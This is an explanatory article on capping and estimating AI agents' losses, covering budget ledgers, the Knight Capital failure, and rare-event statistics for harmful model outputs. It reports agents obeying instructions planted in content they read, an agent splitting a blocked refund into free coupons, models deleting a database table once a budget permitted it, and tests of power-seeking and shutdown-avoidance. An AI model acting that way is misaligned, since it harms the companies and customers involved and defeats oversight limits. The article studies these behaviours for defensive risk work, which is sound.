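The ledger ensures only that total charges stay within the budget. It can do this for any agents, even hostile ones, if it identifies who is acting, counts each reservation exactly once and always uses an up-to-date balance. Whether actual losses stay below the charges depends on the prices, which the ledger cannot correct if they are wrong.

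Keeping the balance on one machine takes little time. In Mohammadi's test, a reservation and its confirmation took 2.6 microseconds. But the test kept everything in memory, and a real company would have to save the balance and coordinate it between machines, which takes longer.

In the main simulation the prices were right by construction. Mohammadi also tried several kinds of wrong price:

| What went wrong | Runs in which losses exceeded the tolerance |
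|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Charges were half what they should have been | 32% |
| Colluding agents' final transfers carried the label "refundable" | 77% |
| The alert also cut average recovery from 75 to 25 per cent | 59% |
| The same, but the software raised its charges five steps into the alert | 39% |

When the charges were four times too high, only 5 per cent of the proposed value went through. A company would notice that within a day and could correct it, but it might not notice charges that were too low until it had losses. This is a good reason to set charges high when they are uncertain.

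The drop in recovery is the most worrying failure because it can happen without an attacker or a mislabelled action. If fifty agents buy the same parts in the same hour and the price then collapses, they will all try to resell those parts to the same few buyers. Each order made during the alert loses an average of 75 cents per dollar, but the ledger still charges only 52 cents. Raising the charges helps only if the software detects the problem almost immediately. Software that detected it ten steps late did no better than software that never detected it.

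Value-at-risk can make the charge even more misleading. Each of the earlier orders with a 4 per cent chance of losing $50,000 would carry a charge of zero, so any number of them would fit within the budget. Mohammadi notes that the budget doesn't depend on value-at-risk. With expected shortfall, each of these orders would carry a charge of $40,000, and six would fit.

### Do agents really act together?

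In the simulation, a shared trigger makes many agents act alike. To check this assumption, Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, which includes customer-service tasks for shops and airlines.

In τ-bench, the task largely determined which outside actions an agent took, such as a refund or a cancellation, and different attempts at the same task agreed far more often than they would by chance. This is weak evidence of herding, since agents that receive the same request should do the same thing.

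The AgentDojo result is more informative because the agents there were working on different tasks and had in common only a planted instruction in something they read. On average, 84 per cent of the agents that read the same instruction took the same outside action, and the figure was at least 48 per cent for each of the 35 instructions. The traces therefore support the assumption that agents act together. They can't show whether recovery also gets worse when they do, because the benchmark doesn't involve reselling the parts.

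### Insuring each action

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, applies ideas from insurance to the same problem. Chen's software compares each action with a safe substitute and charges for the extra risk. The substitute for deleting a database table, for example, is a note that the agent proposed deleting it. If the charge exceeds the remaining budget, the software carries out the substitute or asks a person.

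Chen's guarantee covers a whole series of actions. Suppose that each action's loss exceeds its charge with a probability of at most αᵢ. Then

P(at least one loss exceeds its charge) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ

For a 95 per cent guarantee over fifty actions, each charge can have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The guarantee holds even if the losses are linked, because the chance that at least one charge fails can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of failing.

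With the recovery rates in Mohammadi's simulation, this protection reduces the number of $50,000 orders that fit into the budget from nine to six, because a charge that fails only once in 1,000 times is about $38,000 per order. Somebody also has to estimate the size of a one-in-1,000 loss, and the estimate must allow for days when a price alert ruins everyone's recovery.

Chen tested the software on databases, refunds, online shopping and airline bookings. The refund system needed a budget of 289 units to release half of what the agents asked to do, weighted by seriousness. The database needed 6,457 units, about 22 times as much, mainly because deleting a table is irreversible. The refund system and its losses were simulated, so the ratio is weak evidence about real businesses, but it shows why a company can't copy a budget from one kind of work to another.

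The database tests also show that a small increase in a budget can end its protection, because once the budget covers a catastrophic action, the agent decides whether to take it. In 360 replayed runs, the average loss was $227 with a budget of 6,250 units and $947 with 6,500. The larger budget was enough for deleting a table, and 53 per cent of the runs did so. In a smaller live test with three models, a budget of 500 prevented every loss because it was too small to allow the harmful action. With 6,500, two of the models deleted the table in all five attempts and the third did so in two.

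An early version of the rules had a loophole. A $500 refund cost 675 units, so a budget of 500 blocked it. But coupons of up to $50 were free, and an agent could give away the same $500 as ten coupons. Chen closed the gap by adding up everything that a customer receives from a merchant over a period. If the total is E dollars, the charge is

1.5 × (E − 50), or zero if E is below 50

Ten coupons then also use 675 units of the budget. But an agent that issued them one at a time could still hand out seven, worth $350, before the budget stopped it. So the software now calculates how much of the budget a whole bundle would use before releasing any of it. This works only if the software identifies the ten coupons as one bundle.

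### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stockbrokers have long limited their total exposure, and US law requires them to. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the "market access rule", in November 2010. As printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the rule requires brokers to reject orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds "in the aggregate", both for each customer and for the broker itself. Brokers must also block orders that look like duplicates or have an implausible price or size.

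The broker has to run the checks before the trade. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which explains the rule, gives an example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the staff take two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The broker must also control the limits itself rather than rely on a customer's assurances, for much the same reason that Mohammadi's software doesn't let agents decide how much their own actions count against the budget.

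The rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that a technician missed one of eight servers when Knight was installing new trading software. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program had once counted the shares it bought or sold for a customer so that it could stop when the order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the program.

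A signal meant for the new software started the old program, which had no way to detect when it should stop. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight Capital ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (Los Angeles Times, 2013).

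Knight's unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a position limit of $2 million, but no software connected this limit to the system that sent the orders. The final position was more than 3,000 times the limit. If it had grown at a steady rate, it would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen. The screen didn't show the limits, gave no automatic warnings and fell behind when trading was heavy. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, technicians removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which started the old program on those servers as well.

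Knight's limits for its trading groups also didn't count orders that the firm had sent but that hadn't yet been filled. With that gap, a fast system can send thousands of orders while its recorded position is still within the limit. Mohammadi's ledger avoids this by reserving room in the budget before an action goes out.

Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. Knight fixed that fault but did not check whether anything would stop a different one. An enforced limit on the firm's total exposure could have capped the losses from both errors. Like a charger's rated power, such a limit applies whatever the cause, so nobody has to foresee specific faults such as the forgotten program on the eighth server.

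The rule lets the broker choose the size of the limit. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) says that choosing a dollar amount takes "reasonable business judgment" and that brokers should be able to justify their choice. It also says that brokers with separate control systems must coordinate them. Otherwise, five systems with a limit of $2 million each could allow a total of $10 million.

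Brokers can raise a customer's limit during the day if needed. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokers' self-regulatory body, recommends documenting the approval and restoring the original limit afterwards. This matches the separately approved exceptions in Mohammadi's design. A company that gives agents a budget would need similar controls, or temporary increases could gradually become the normal limit.

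### Does the whole market need a brake?

A broker's limits mainly protect the broker. Knight's trades also moved the price of 37 stocks by more than 10 per cent and made up more than half of all trading in those stocks. Other investors got better or worse prices as a result, and no limit on their own accounts could have prevented that.

If 1,000 firms each gave their agents a budget of $250,000, a regulator could add up the budgets, as a grid planner adds up rated powers, and get $250 million. But that total would limit only the charges against the budgets. When one firm's agents sell shares, the price falls for everyone who holds them, and the fall may prompt other agents to sell too. Each firm's losses then depend on what other firms' agents do, so limits on each firm can't by themselves rule out a crash.

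Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised this problem in a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She warned that AI agents could make a market panic worse if they respond similarly to the same triggers. She asked whether markets need guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, but left the question open. For now, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though she noted that this could change quickly.

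The Bank is studying the question with simulations. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported in April that the Bank's tests would focus on herding that could amplify selloffs. According to Breeden, the Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which design features of agents cause herding. They can also use the simulations to explore whether agents' goals could include the public interest.

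A market-wide breaker seems worth adding to limits on each firm. It can react only after prices have moved, and Mohammadi's results suggest that its value depends heavily on how soon it detects the damage. Share prices are visible within a fraction of a second, so a breaker can work reasonably well on a stock exchange. It would be much less useful against agents that sign contracts or send out files, because weeks may pass before anyone notices a loss.

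### A share position and a leaked file

Trading limits work well partly because shares are unusually easy to price. Suppose an agent buys 1,000 shares at $20. The position is worth $20,000, and the firm can lose at most that amount on it, plus fees. The market shows a new price every moment, so the firm can update the charge. If the position gets too large, the firm can usually sell some of it, although perhaps at a bad price. Two positions of $20,000 also use up $40,000 of the limit, whichever agents bought them. (Shares sold without owning them are the exception, because they have no maximum loss.)

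Now suppose an agent emails a file of 1,000 customer records to a stranger. The file has no market price. The stranger may delete it, sell it or use it to break into the customers' accounts, and the company can't buy it back, because any number of copies may exist. Much of the harm falls on the customers, so the company's books wouldn't show the full loss.

Adding up charges doesn't work well for files either. If a second agent sends the same file to the same stranger, it does almost no further damage, yet a ledger would charge for it again. A ledger can also charge too little, which is more dangerous. One file might list diagnoses by patient number, and another might match the numbers to names. Each may be fairly harmless alone, so a ledger could give both a low charge, but anyone with both files can see each named patient's diagnoses.

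Neither budget system solves this. Mohammadi allows separate charges for money and data, but the simulation covers only money. Chen's software charges nothing for reading data, though it keeps a separate record of what agents read. Chen leaves the pricing of privacy to future work and doesn't claim that the software prevents data theft. Chen also writes that no budget can price the reversal of an obligation to a third party, but in the tests the software assigned charges to emails and flight bookings and allowed them once the budget was large enough.

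A company could still count records instead of pricing them. If its agents may send at most 1,000 customer records outside the company each day, and every route out passes through the ledger, a day's leaks can affect no more than 1,000 customers. This limit doesn't depend on a probability estimate. But the count treats a record with a postal address the same as one with a diagnosis, and it wouldn't include a password in the text of an email.

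## Can rare-event statistics stand in for a maximum?

A company can test how often its agents leak a password in an email. Suppose it gives an agent *n* tasks, chosen independently from the kinds of work it will do, and no password leaks. If the true chance of a leak is *p* per task, the chance of this clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ

This falls below 5 per cent when *p* is greater than about 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as a 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate. Three thousand clean tasks support a rate of at most 1 in 1,000, and it takes about three million to support a rate of one in a million. A single leak along the way raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and the company then needs 4.7 million tasks. (Slightly stricter formulas gave the earlier limits of 1.3 per cent for 300 simulated trading days and 0.74 per cent for 500 emails.)

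If each task takes ten minutes and 100 agents work at a time, three million tasks take about seven months. The company would have to start again after switching to a new model, because the old model's results are not certain to hold for the new one.

Even a one-in-a-million failure rate can mean frequent failures. If people use the agent a million times a day, the company should expect one leak a day on average, and at least one on 63 per cent of days. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour nobody observed during development is likely to become prominent once the public uses a model.

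### A million years of testing

Butler and Finelli (1993) described this problem for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software that is allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. One copy failing at exactly that rate would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years.

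Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. The owner of one machine can ignore such a fault, but in a fleet of a million machines it would cause an error about every 44 hours.

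They also worked out what a clean record should lead someone to expect, if that person knows nothing else about the software. After t₀ hours without a failure,

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 clean hours is even, and the chance of another 9,000 is only one in ten. The developers' past success helps less than one might hope. If their last ten products all met the target, the same kind of calculation gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it.

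AI companies have an advantage over aircraft makers, who could rarely afford to test more than ten copies of a system. Agents are easy to copy, and some can work through test tasks much faster than real ones arrive. But the number of tests matters only relative to the number of uses. If an agent passes *n* tests without a failure and then does *N* tasks, the test results are compatible with an average of up to 3N/n failures. After three million tests without a failure, a firm whose agents do 1,000 tasks a day could still expect up to about four failures in ten years, which it may well accept. For a provider whose agents do a billion tasks a day, the limit is 1,000 failures a day.

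### Forecasting the riskiest query

Counting only failures ignores how close a model came to failing on the other queries. A model might refuse two dangerous requests in a test, although it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering the first and a 1 in a trillion chance of answering the second. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the query's elicitation probability, and uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast that of the riskiest query in a much larger deployment.

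The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample instead of the average. Under fairly general conditions, these largest values follow one of three patterns. The tail of the distribution can stop at a hard upper limit, shrink roughly exponentially, or shrink more slowly than that. Jones and colleagues assume the exponential pattern, known as the Gumbel case, for a score that they calculate from each elicitation probability *p*:

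ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a riskier query. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores the Gumbel case gives a straight line,

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where *a* is negative. Let Q(n) be the score that only one query in *n* exceeds. Then S(Q(n)) is 1/n, and solving for the score gives

Q(n) = −(log n + b) ÷ a

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test, extend it to the size of the deployment, and convert the resulting score back into a probability. The table shows an invented example in which the fitted line passes through the first two rows.

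| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 3 | Forecast |

Here, each tenfold increase in queries halves the number of zeros. A tester who only counted harmful answers to the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly have seen none, yet the forecast is that a million queries would include one that produces a harmful answer about a third of the time.

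Jones and colleagues tried this on two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, another model wrote 100,000 queries meant to extract harmful information. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. They compared these forecasts with those from a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores and so depends mostly on ordinary queries.

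| | Gumbel method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| The same error as a factor | About 50 | About 250 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

When the test grew from 100 queries to 1,000, the Gumbel method's average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude to 1.3, while the log-normal fit barely improved. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they make a model look safer than it is, so the last row is probably the best argument for the method. A 50-fold error is still too large for setting an insurance premium or a budget, but a forecast with that error may be good enough to warn a developer that a problem will appear after release.

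The riskiest query isn't the only source of danger. If each of *n* queries gets one answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that the total risk could be high even when no single query was likely to succeed.

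In their test closest to agents, the researchers asked a Claude model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, using 100,000 sets of standing instructions such as "assist a sales team". Their forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. The researchers acknowledge, however, that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended situations.

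### A kind of input that the test missed

The method did worse in a later trial on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used prompts labelled "toxic" that users had sent to a chatbot. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the line fitted to 250 prompts gave a figure about 60 times too low for another 2,050 prompts.

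Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the forecast assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the test data and that the test includes the kinds of input that will turn out to be riskiest. The second assumption can fail even when the test and the deployment sample the same population fairly. In one of their experiments, specially optimized attacks made up 0.32 per cent of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts had an 87 per cent chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 had a 94 per cent chance of containing at least one. When the test contained none, the fitted line described only the milder prompts.

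For the fifty purchasing agents, a supplier's price alert could be such an input. If alerts arrive on one day in 500, a test on 100 randomly chosen days has an 82 per cent chance of including no alert days. The scores from the other days may be accurate, but they do not measure what the agents do when an alert arrives.

Better statistics can't recover information that the test doesn't contain, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. They train it so that its riskiest scores fall close to the line that a small test would predict, and they restrict the training so that it doesn't make the forecast accurate by raising the risk. In their two main experiments, a password-guarding game and a simulated maze with traps, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of about 60 and 14 and also reduced the worst risks. The idea is promising, but the language models tested had at most 8 billion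 parameters, which is small by current standards. The training also needs examples of the rare inputs, so it can't prepare a model for kinds of input that nobody has thought to include.

Attackers make the second assumption even harder to satisfy. Jones and colleagues assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but note that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. An attacker who finds one prompt that works can send it a million times, however rare it was in the test.

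### Making failures common enough to count

To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues need each query's elicitation probability. They usually used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be read directly from the model's own calculations. This takes little compute but misses every other way to convey the same information. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes such forecasts, which help to anticipate when failures will emerge at scale, from methods that estimate the probability of one particular rare event. Importance sampling is the best-known of these methods.

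Importance sampling collects answers from a second model that misbehaves more often, then corrects for the difference. Let p(x) be the original model's probability of giving answer *x*, let q(x) be the second model's, and let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The estimate is the average, over *k* answers from the second model, of

h(x) × p(x) ÷ q(x)

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the second model does so half the time. In 500 answers from the original, a tester has only a 5 per cent chance of seeing a harmful one. In 500 from the second model, the tester would see about 250. If each of these is 5,000 times as likely under the second model as under the original, the tester counts each as 1/5,000 of a harmful answer. The total is 0.05 harmful answers in 500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original model's rate.

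Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, built their second model by altering the original's internal signals to make it less likely to refuse. To show why the method is needed, they first put 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models, without any jailbreak (a trick to get around safety training), and collected 10,000 answers to each request. The table gives the share of requests that drew a harmful answer.

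| Model | One answer, always using the likeliest next word | At least one of 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one answer per request would make Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe and would miss most of the requests that can draw a harmful answer from either model. Importance sampling matched the results from 10,000 answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

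Another AI model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes matter more as the number of answers grows. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, 63 per cent of requests would appear to draw a harmful answer even from a perfectly safe model. The judge can't have been that unreliable on Olmo-3-7B, since it flagged answers to only 17.9 per cent of the requests. But that result is little evidence of its accuracy on the other models, whose answers it may have misjudged more often. The increase from 1.6 to 74.0 per cent therefore seems real, though its size is somewhat uncertain.

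The estimates are also very sensitive to wording, so a precise estimate for one wording can miss a much higher risk in another. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28 per cent with the worst rewording.

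Combining many such estimates gives a better picture. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose harm probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* independent new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30 per cent of the reworded requests and predicted the worst cases among the other 70 per cent quite accurately. However, they split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups. This made the task much easier than predicting the answers to new kinds of request.

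### From one answer to a long task

Everything so far concerns a model's text replies to questions. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and importance sampling becomes less stable as the output gets longer. The correction p(x) ÷ q(x) is the product of one ratio for each token, the small pieces in which a model produces text. If the second model's probabilities are 1 per cent too high at every token, the correction is off by a factor of about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens. A few answers with very large weights can then dominate the estimate.

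Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to control this. They train the second model to produce the rare event more often, and limit the training when the weights start to vary too much. They tested more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. Deleted databases and irreversible payments motivated the work, but the tests used GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. The events tested were properties of text that the researchers could verify independently.

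*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need the second model. It samples only from the original and periodically shifts computation toward half-finished answers that look likely to end in the rare event. This may suit agents better, since testers don't have to build a deliberately harmful agent, but they still need a way to tell which half-finished answers are getting closer to a failure.

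Angell and colleagues tested only single replies. They suggest adding a simulated user to test longer conversations. Testing an agent would also require simulated websites, colleagues and suppliers. If the simulated supplier always accepts cancellations and the real one doesn't, the tester can estimate the failure rate in the simulation very precisely and still be wrong about the rate in use.

According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's deployment simulation estimates how common a behaviour is on realistic prompts, but loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough. Testers can measure common failures on realistic tasks, or concentrate on tasks that provoke rare failures. They can convert results from the second kind of test into a rate in real use only if they know how often each provoking task occurs, and nobody has that record for new kinds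 of work.

Measuring rarer failures also requires a more accurate judge. A judge that wrongly flags 1 run in 10,000 can't measure a failure rate of one in a million, because it would raise about 100 false alarms for every real failure. Missed failures are worse, because more samples don't help if the judge never recognizes a certain kind of harm.

### How often is not how much

Knowing exactly how often agents leak passwords would not establish how large the loss from one leak could be. In Angell and colleagues' formula, h(x) is 1 for any harmful answer, whether mildly harmful or catastrophic. A company that used the same method for database errors would count deleting one row and deleting every table as one failure each. If a failure happens once in a million tasks and costs $100, the average loss at a million tasks a day is $100 a day. If each failure costs $10 million, the average loss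 rises to $10 million a day, while the measured failure rate stays the same.

Extreme value theory can be applied directly to the size of losses, and in one case it even yields a maximum. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, gives the standard formula. Among losses above some high threshold, the share that exceed it by more than *y* is approximately

(1 + ξy ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

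Here σ sets the scale, and ξ, the tail index, sets the shape. If ξ is zero, the share shrinks exponentially. If ξ is positive, the share shrinks more slowly, so very large losses are more common. If ξ is negative, no loss can exceed the threshold by more than σ ÷ |ξ|.

Suppose a company studies its agents' losses above $50,000 and finds that σ is $10,000.

| Tail index ξ | Largest possible loss |
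|---|---|
| −0.1 | $150,000 |
| −0.01 | $1,050,000 |
| 0 or higher | No limit |

The company would need a very precise estimate of ξ to know which row applies. With 100 losses above the threshold, the standard error (the typical sampling error) is about 0.09, so an estimate of −0.1 would be compatible with all three rows. Settling the question could take thousands of large losses, and few companies would last long enough to record that many.

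Zhou's experiments show that such estimates can easily mislead. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, a small disturbance to a model's inputs seemed to raise the tail index of its toxicity scores by 0.28. The estimate used only the top 5 per cent of scores, 100 per condition, and the fit passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. In another case, all four models appeared to have heavy tails because the scores couldn't go above 1. When Zhou rescaled the scores to remove this ceiling, the tails were light.

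An estimated limit of $150,000 is also not enforced, unlike the cap on the purchasing agents' orders. It only summarizes past losses, so an agent can exceed it after the company connects that agent to a larger bank account.

### Two fleets with the same failure rate

Suppose a company has capped each agent's loss at $1,000 a day and measured the failure rate perfectly. It runs 10,000 agents, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day and losing the full $1,000. The table compares a fleet whose agents fail independently with one whose agents all fail on the same days.

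| | Independent failures | Perfectly correlated failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per day | 10 | 10 |
| Average loss per day | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Days with no failures | About 1 in 22,000 | 999 in 1,000 |
| Loss on the worst day in 1,000 | About $21,000 | $10 million |
| Largest possible loss in a day | $10 million | $10 million |

The fleets have the same average, but the correlated fleet's bad day costs nearly 500 times as much. Only the sum of the agents' maxima, in the last row, protects the company if it doesn't know which fleet it has.

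A trial run would probably make the more dangerous fleet look safer. Over 100 days, the independent fleet would have about 1,000 failures, while the correlated fleet would have a 90 per cent chance of having none. Its owner might then treat the trial as a million independent agent-days without a failure and conclude from the 3/n rule that the failure rate is at most 3 in a million. The true rate is more than 300 times that limit. The rule requires independent trials, and the correlated fleet provided only 100, one per day. Used correctly, the rule gives an upper limit of 3 per cent, which is correct but too high to show that the fleet is safe.

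Testing each agent separately avoids this mistake and measures the average rate, but it doesn't show whether the agents fail on the same days. In an analysis of recorded runs, Mohammadi found that agents that share a model and read the same message often act alike. A company that wants to assume its agents fail independently would have to show that they do.

Butler and Finelli explain why it is so hard to test whether failures are independent. Engineers had hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write several versions of a program and using the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures are independent, two versions fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, the system is 1,000 times less reliable than its designers think. Yet a test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint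 failure.

Where failures are common enough to study, assuming that they are independent has given poor predictions. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which researchers ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason is that different programmers make similar mistakes. Another, which Littlewood and Strigini add, is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the next is more likely to fail on it too. Thousands of agents that run on one model share all its weaknesses, so there is even less reason to expect them to fail independently than there was for 27 versions by different programmers.

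A measured failure rate limits how often disasters can happen, whatever the correlation. Each agent fails on 1 day in 1,000, so all 10,000 can fail together on at most 1 day in 1,000. More generally, the chance that at least *k* agents fail on the same day is at most the average number of daily failures divided by *k*. With an average of 10, the chance that 1,000 or more fail together is at most 1 per cent. This helps a company decide whether a risk is tolerable, provided its tests included the conditions that make agents fail together. But the $10 million in the table comes from the $1,000 cap on each agent, and without that cap the same failure rate would be compatible with a loss of any size.

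## What can stress tests and insurance do when nobody can list the causes of loss?

A company can run a stress test without knowing how often its agents fail, because the test assumes that something bad has happened and calculates the loss. For the fifty purchasing agents, the company might assume that a false price alert makes every agent place a $50,000 order, and that it recovers only a quarter of the money. The loss would then be $1.875 million.

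Bank supervisors use scenario tests of this kind to check whether a bank would survive a severe but plausible crisis. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) apply the method to AI agents. Both are economists in the US Federal Reserve System, but the views in the paper are their own, not the Fed's. They also describe sensitivity analysis, which measures the effect of changing one factor, and reverse stress testing, which they think matters most for agents.

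### Starting from the failure

A scenario test covers only events that somebody has thought of. The purchasing company could test a false alert, a hacked supplier and a faulty update, and then lose its money to something it hadn't tested. In a reverse stress test, the company starts with an outcome it could not survive and works backward to what would have to happen first.

Suppose that losing $2 million in a day would bankrupt it.

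1. If the company recovers nothing, 40 orders at the $50,000 cap are enough. If it recovers a quarter, it takes 54.
2. Forty orders need only 40 of the 50 agents to buy once. Fifty-four orders need some of them to buy twice.
3. The orders turn into losses only if nobody stops the agents before the last one and the suppliers won't cancel.
4. Many things could make 40 agents buy on the same day, such as a price alert, a change to the shared model, or an instruction that someone has planted in a supplier's catalogue.

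The list in step 4 will never be complete, but the company doesn't need it to be. If nothing is recovered, purchasing can bankrupt the company only if a fortieth order goes through. Software that refuses this order, for example by keeping a running budget, therefore also blocks the purchasing routes to bankruptcy that nobody has listed.

A reverse stress test replaces a list of causes with a list of unacceptable outcomes and the actions that lead to them. This list is usually shorter, but an agent with a browser and a code interpreter can add to it. The test still depends on knowing how the agents could cause each outcome. If agents that place orders can also read customer records, for example, a leak could cost the company $2 million in fines and lawsuits even if they never place an order.

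Working backwards can also show that a target that looks strict is too loose. Nagaraj and Lee consider a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the chance of an irreversible catastrophe in any one session. In their simulation, human review alone could not reduce the chance below 6.6 in 10,000. That meets the target but still means about 660 catastrophes in a million sessions.

### One attack can worsen everything

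Banks estimate the average loss on a loan by multiplying the chance of default, the share of the money they would lose, and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee propose a similar product for one kind of harm from an agent:

expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The probability grows with the number of steps the agent takes before anyone checks its work. If each step has the same chance *h* of a harmful action, the chance of at least one in *T* steps is

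1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

With a hazard of 0.1 per cent per step, the probability of at least one failure is 4.9 per cent over 50 steps and 9.5 per cent over 100. It slightly less than doubles because the second 50 steps can add a first failure only to runs that got through the first 50 without one. Nagaraj and Lee write that doubling the steps raises the probability "super-linearly" when the hazard is small, but their formula implies this slower growth. Long unsupervised runs are still riskier than short ones.

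Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by the share that nobody repairs. The company must detect harm in time and then undo it, so the repaired share is the chance of timely detection multiplied by the chance of undoing the harm once detected. The blast radius is the number of records, accounts or dollars the agent can reach, including those an attacker could reach through its unused permissions.

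In a hypothetical example of how the factors combine, an agent takes 50 steps per session, and each exposed customer record costs $100 unless the company repairs the damage.

| | Ordinary session | Session under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful action per step | 0.1% | 5% |
| Chance over 50 steps | 4.9% | 92.3% |
| Share of the harm repaired | 60% | 10% |
| Remaining harm per record | $40 | $90 |
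| Records within reach | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected harm | About $1,950 | About $831,000 |

The attacker makes the agent misbehave, hides the evidence and opens dormant permissions, so all three factors get worse together. If 1 session in 100 is under attack, the average harm per session is about $10,200. Averaging each factor separately and then multiplying the averages would give about $2,500, a quarter of the true figure.

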